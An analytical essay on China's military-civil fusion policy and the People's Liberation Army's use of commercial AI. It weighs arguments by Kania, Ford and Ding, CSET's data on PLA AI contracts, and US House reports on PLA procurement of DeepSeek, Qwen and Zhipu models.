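Bitzinger, Evron and Yang (2021) write in *China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* that Western analysts worry mainly about how much fusion will strengthen the PLA and whether dual-use technology will reach it through Chinese partners. Analysts disagree more about how well the policy works. In 2017 Elsa Kania saw it as a way for the PLA to gain access to commercial AI. In 2018 a senior American official argued that China would pass anything useful to its military. Others, including Kania by 2021, have read the policy as an attempt to repair a weak system.

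### A route to commercial AI

Four months after the AI plan came out, Kania argued in *Battlefield Singularity* that fusion could let the PLA take full advantage of private companies' progress. She based much of her case on those companies' technical ability. Chinese teams had dominated ImageNet, a leading image-recognition contest, in 2016 and 2017, and the start-up Yitu had just won a face-recognition contest run by an American intelligence research agency. If Beijing could connect such firms to the armed forces, the PLA would not have to develop their technology itself.

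The AI plan supports this reading, since the State Council wants civilian researchers to work on defence projects and AI "of all kinds" to be used in defence innovation. Some links between civilian and military research predate the plan. Baidu led a national deep-learning laboratory that opened in March 2017, and one of its partners was Beihang University, which works closely with the PLA. A shared laboratory makes it easier for a search company's ideas to reach weapons researchers, but it isn't evidence that any did.

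Kania also suggested that closer ties between universities, industry and the military could give China an edge over the United States in putting AI to military use. The plan can't show whether she was right, because it sets out what Chinese officials want and does not compare it with what Americans already do. She hedged the claim with "could" and "may", and noted that the PLA seemed to have no formal AI strategy of its own. Lorand Laskai made a similar argument in a 2018 article for China Brief, citing examples such as the JD.com supply drills.

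### "Any given technology"

Christopher Ford was the US assistant secretary of state responsible for nonproliferation, and his bureau reviewed more than 100,000 export licences and visa applications a year. Ford (2018) wrote in *Chinese Technology Transfer Challenges to U.S. Export Control Policy* that when a supplier sells sensitive goods to a civilian buyer abroad, the buyer promises to keep them in civilian use. The supplier relies on barriers inside the buyer's country to enforce that promise. Fusion is a policy of removing those barriers, and Xi oversees it personally, so no company or ministry can make a promise that overrides it. Ford concluded that if China can get a technology and its officials think it useful for the military, the military will have it "pretty much no matter what".

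The claim about promises is the stronger of his two. An exporter can do little to check how a Chinese customer uses a product, and a customer under pressure from the Party may not be able to keep its word. The claim that transfer is all but certain is harder to accept. It is also hard to test, because if a technology never reached the PLA, anyone can suppose that officials didn't want it.

Ford did not mention the AI plan. His main example was the 2016 American indictment of China General Nuclear Power, a state-owned company, for conspiracy to help produce nuclear material in China. That case involved a state firm illegally obtaining foreign know-how, so it has little bearing on whether private Chinese companies give their software to the military.

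Two other American officials, Vice President Mike Pence and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo, said that Chinese law obliged companies to share technology with the military. Kania and Laskai, in their 2021 brief for CNAS, found no such law. The investor Peter Thiel had cited an amendment to China's constitution, but they thought he meant an amendment to the Communist Party's constitution, which lists fusion among several strategies for members to carry out. China's legislature had a draft law on fusion by late 2018 but had made little progress with it by 2020.

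The legal point is less conclusive than it seems, because China's security laws impose vague duties on everyone to help protect the state, and Kania and Laskai accepted that the authorities could force a company to give up a technology without any law. They doubted that this happened routinely. Companies have stalled even when regulators asked for data. The ride-hailing firm Didi once answered a request for user data with paper printouts, and Tencent and Alibaba at first refused to give the central bank data for a credit-scoring scheme.

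Ford's view, or something close to it, entered American rules in May 2020, when President Trump ordered officials to deny or cancel visas for Chinese students and researchers from universities involved in fusion. *Technology transfers to the PRC military and U.S. countermeasures* (Ford, 2020) presented the order as a response to security threats. Concern about China's military modernisation has also led the Commerce Department to restrict exports to institutes working on military AI. The COINS Act of 2025 prohibits some American investment in Chinese technology, and the House Select Committee on China wants to extend it to biotechnology.

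The visa order defined fusion as actions to acquire and divert foreign technology. The U.S. State Department's *What is Military-Civil Fusion (MCF)?* also described theft as part of the strategy. Kania and Laskai objected that this describes technology transfer in general. Stealing a chip design abroad is a different problem from letting a Chinese start-up bid for a navy contract, and a visa rule aimed at universities with a fusion programme will miss thieves who have no connection to those universities.

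### A remedy for weakness

Kania and Laskai drew the opposite conclusion from Xi's attention to fusion, reasoning that leaders would not set up a commission to fix something that already worked. They called fusion "primarily aspirational" and pointed to how few private companies took part. Chinese experts estimated that 2 per cent of private high-tech firms did defence work in 2019, mostly in supporting roles, up from less than 1 per cent in 2010. Licensing rules shut out companies with foreign or Hong Kong investors, including many of the best known. The security company Qihoo 360 moved its listing from the United States to China, apparently to show its loyalty.

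Since 2015, Chinese governments and investors had set up more than 35 fusion funds, which together expected to raise about $68.5 billion. But some seem to have overstated what they raised or left it unspent, and Kania and Laskai wondered whether others were simply passing money back to the state arms makers.

This was a change of emphasis for both authors. In 2017 Kania wrote about what fusion might allow the PLA to do, and by 2021 she was asking how much of it had happened. But in an article for Defense One (2021), she and Laskai called American concerns legitimate while criticising the Trump administration's exaggerations. In *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion* (2023), Kania told a US congressional commission that fusion was a "consequential component" of Beijing's strategy.

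CSET's *Don't Underestimate China's Military-Civil Fusion Efforts*, a reply to the sceptics, cited a Reuters report that the genomics company BGI had worked with the Chinese military. It also quoted a former CIA official who believed that Chinese companies help the security services whenever asked. Such cases are evidence that the state can get what it wants from a particular firm, but Kania and Laskai doubted whether thousands of suppliers, laboratories and military buyers routinely work together. Developing complex weapons requires that kind of cooperation, which is hard to obtain through coercion.

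The political scientist Jeffrey Ding tried to measure the difference in *The Best of Both Worlds?* (2025), a paper under revision for the journal Security Studies. He began with a puzzle. American policymakers and researchers increasingly believe that China has a decisive advantage in civil-military integration, while Chinese assessments put China far behind the United States. Ding compared how far the defence and commercial sectors share assets through four channels:

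- research and development
- technology and technical know-how
- infrastructure
- financial investment

He checked the method against past assessments of the Soviet Union, then applied it to China. He found that China uses common technologies, facilities and people significantly less efficiently than the United States does.

Beijing answers its critics by calling them hypocrites whose own countries do the same. The charge is fair when it comes to aims. American universities and companies worked with the Pentagon on the internet, GPS and stealth aircraft, and Chinese scholars use the term 军民融合 for the American system too. More recently, Asia Times reported that the Pentagon awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. The charge is weaker on consent, because Chinese companies have much less room to refuse than American ones. Google withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon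 AI programme, and an American company that objects to an official demand can go to court or to the newspapers.

### Who won the PLA's AI contracts

Until recently, this argument relied on examples and estimates. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected better data for the CSET report *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, using 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They identified the notices with keyword searches and language models, and checked a sample by hand. The contracts ranged from drones and image recognition to logistics software, and went to 1,560 organisations. They looked closely at the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, counting subsidiaries with their parent companies where they could.

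They sorted the 338 into three groups. A "nontraditional vendor" is a company that does not report any state ownership.

| Supplier | Organisations with two or more contracts | Total known value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

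Nontraditional vendors made up nearly three quarters of the 338 suppliers and won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups. But 11 of the top 15 suppliers were still state-owned companies or defence-linked research institutions, led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 92 contracts and the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group (CETC) with 90. Only one nontraditional vendor, iFlytek Digital, won at least 20.

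Nontraditional vendors have a larger share of contracts by number than by value. State-owned companies took about 63 per cent of the known value that went to the three groups, and nontraditional vendors took 26 per cent. These shares are rough, because more than a fifth of the notices for companies and over a third of those for research institutions gave no price. All the priced contracts in the collection totalled only $535.5 million over two years, while China's annual military spending is several hundred billion dollars.

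Some of the purchases match uses the State Council named in the AI plan. iFlytek Digital won work on a decision-support system. Beijing Magicode, which has its offices in a military-civil fusion industrial park, won three contracts. It advertises combat simulations that the PLA uses for training and wargaming. Tsinghua University, a civilian institution, won a contract for software that generates false targets for drones. East China Normal University, which an Australian tracker of defence links rated "low risk", won five contracts, including one on navigation for unmanned vehicles.

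Some companies labeled "nontraditional" are fairly close to the state. Sichuan Tengden, which won six contracts, sold a combat drone to the PLA's Rocket Force in one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying a complete weapon system. A former senior engineer at a state aircraft design institute founded the company, and two regional governments invested heavily in it. Tengden still counts as nontraditional because the classification relies on what companies report about themselves. McFaul and colleagues acknowledged that many such vendors almost certainly have hidden or informal ties to the state.

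The PLA also does not publish classified contracts, and major weapons have usually gone to state firms without open competition. An analyst who sees only public tenders may therefore see the part of the market where small companies do best. Missing data also affect the finding that all three groups won just over 60 per cent of the contracts they were known to have bid for, because the notices name only the three most competitive bidders and so leave out many losing bids.

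The PLA announced 1,039 AI-related awards between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a rise of 20 per cent (the study gives 16, an arithmetic slip). The study calls it unclear whether fusion was responsible, since China's technology industry had grown enormously over the same years. Two thirds of the nontraditional vendors date from after 2010, so many were founded while both fusion and the industry's growth were under way. The study has no comparable figures from before 2017, so it cannot show whether the AI plan made any difference.

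CSET's announcement of a related article by two of the authors, *Civilian Tech Is Powering China's Military* (2025), was less cautious. It described China as integrating civilian innovation into its forces "through" fusion. The change in official vocabulary makes the cause even harder to trace. *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a 2026 article in The Diplomat, argued that Beijing dropped the phrase but kept the strategy. Cheung's *Back to the Future* (2025) described a newer policy, National Strategic Integration, as opaque and still at an early stage.

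### DeepSeek and Qwen in PLA documents

Since 2024 the PLA has also shown interest in large language models from Chinese companies, many of which are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. In January 2026 John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, wrote that PLA systems used a DeepSeek model that the American chipmaker Nvidia had helped improve. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, had already concluded from procurement papers that the PLA was using DeepSeek, according to an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily.

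In November 2026, a joint investigation by two committees of the US House of Representatives added more detail. Their main concern was American business, as the title of the announcement suggests, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026). The report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) compares these models to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which was cheap, worked well and proved expensive to remove. The PLA does not appear in the headings of the report's five findings, though an annex covers the AI company Zhipu and the PLA's Cyberspace Force. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reported that the committees drew on hearings, government advisories, classified briefings and briefings from three American companies.

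The passages on the PLA rest largely on purchasing records. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes them. In October 2024 a military buyer wanted Zhipu's GLM models on an office network. In January 2026 another sought servers for a command system that could run both DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. In a notice of 10 July, a military buyer specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, a closed network on which soldiers practise attacks, and asked for support with "intelligent penetration".

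These notices are good evidence of what PLA units wanted but weaker evidence of what they have. The committees did not identify any live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. Some of the coverage blurred the difference between wanting the models and using them. ChinaTechNews' *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) said the PLA was "actively using" them for training exercises.

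The notices also reveal little about the companies, because a PLA unit can download an open-weight model without asking its maker, just as an American start-up can, and pay an ordinary contractor for servers to run it. Kania was right that the PLA would gain from commercial AI, but the PLA can gain in this way without a fusion policy or DeepSeek's cooperation. Nor does this use of open-weight models support Ford's claim, because a model that is free to the whole world has not crossed any barrier inside China.

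Zhipu may be a different case. The committees reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited the company's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. They had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between Zhipu and the unit, but did not say what the visitors discussed. Any joint work would be closer to what the State Council intended than downloads are.

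### How purchases can grow while integration lags

Ding's finding and CSET's are compatible because they measure different things. If a start-up sold the imaginary ship-counting program to the navy, CSET's count of contracts would rise by one. The company might still have no access to a naval test range, no part in planning the navy's research and no investor willing to wait years for a military order. Ding's measure would then show some movement in the technology channel and very little in the other three.

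The 2 per cent estimate from 2019 is compatible with a long list of new suppliers because 2 per cent of a large industry is still many companies. If China had 100,000 private high-tech firms, to take a round number, 2 per cent would be 2,000, far more than the 243 nontraditional vendors in CSET's group. Those 2,000 could supply a large part of the PLA's AI even if the other 98 per cent had no part in it.

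Military purchases of commercial AI can also rise while the barriers to them remain. As the technology improves and gets cheaper, a military buyer has more reason to put up with the same slow licensing and secrecy rules. China could also become more integrated every year and still not close the gap with the United States, which is continuing to integrate too. The Pentagon's 2025 contracts with the leading AI companies are the kind of deal that Chinese advocates of fusion have long envied.

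The gap may matter more in the long run than the current number of contracts. In earlier work on how electricity changed warfare, Ding and Allan Dafoe argued that such general-purpose technologies affect armed forces broadly and after long delays, and favour those that can draw on a strong civilian industry. If AI follows the same pattern, a few hundred small software contracts will be a poorer indicator of the PLA's prospects than whether its engineers can keep working with the companies that build the next generation of models.
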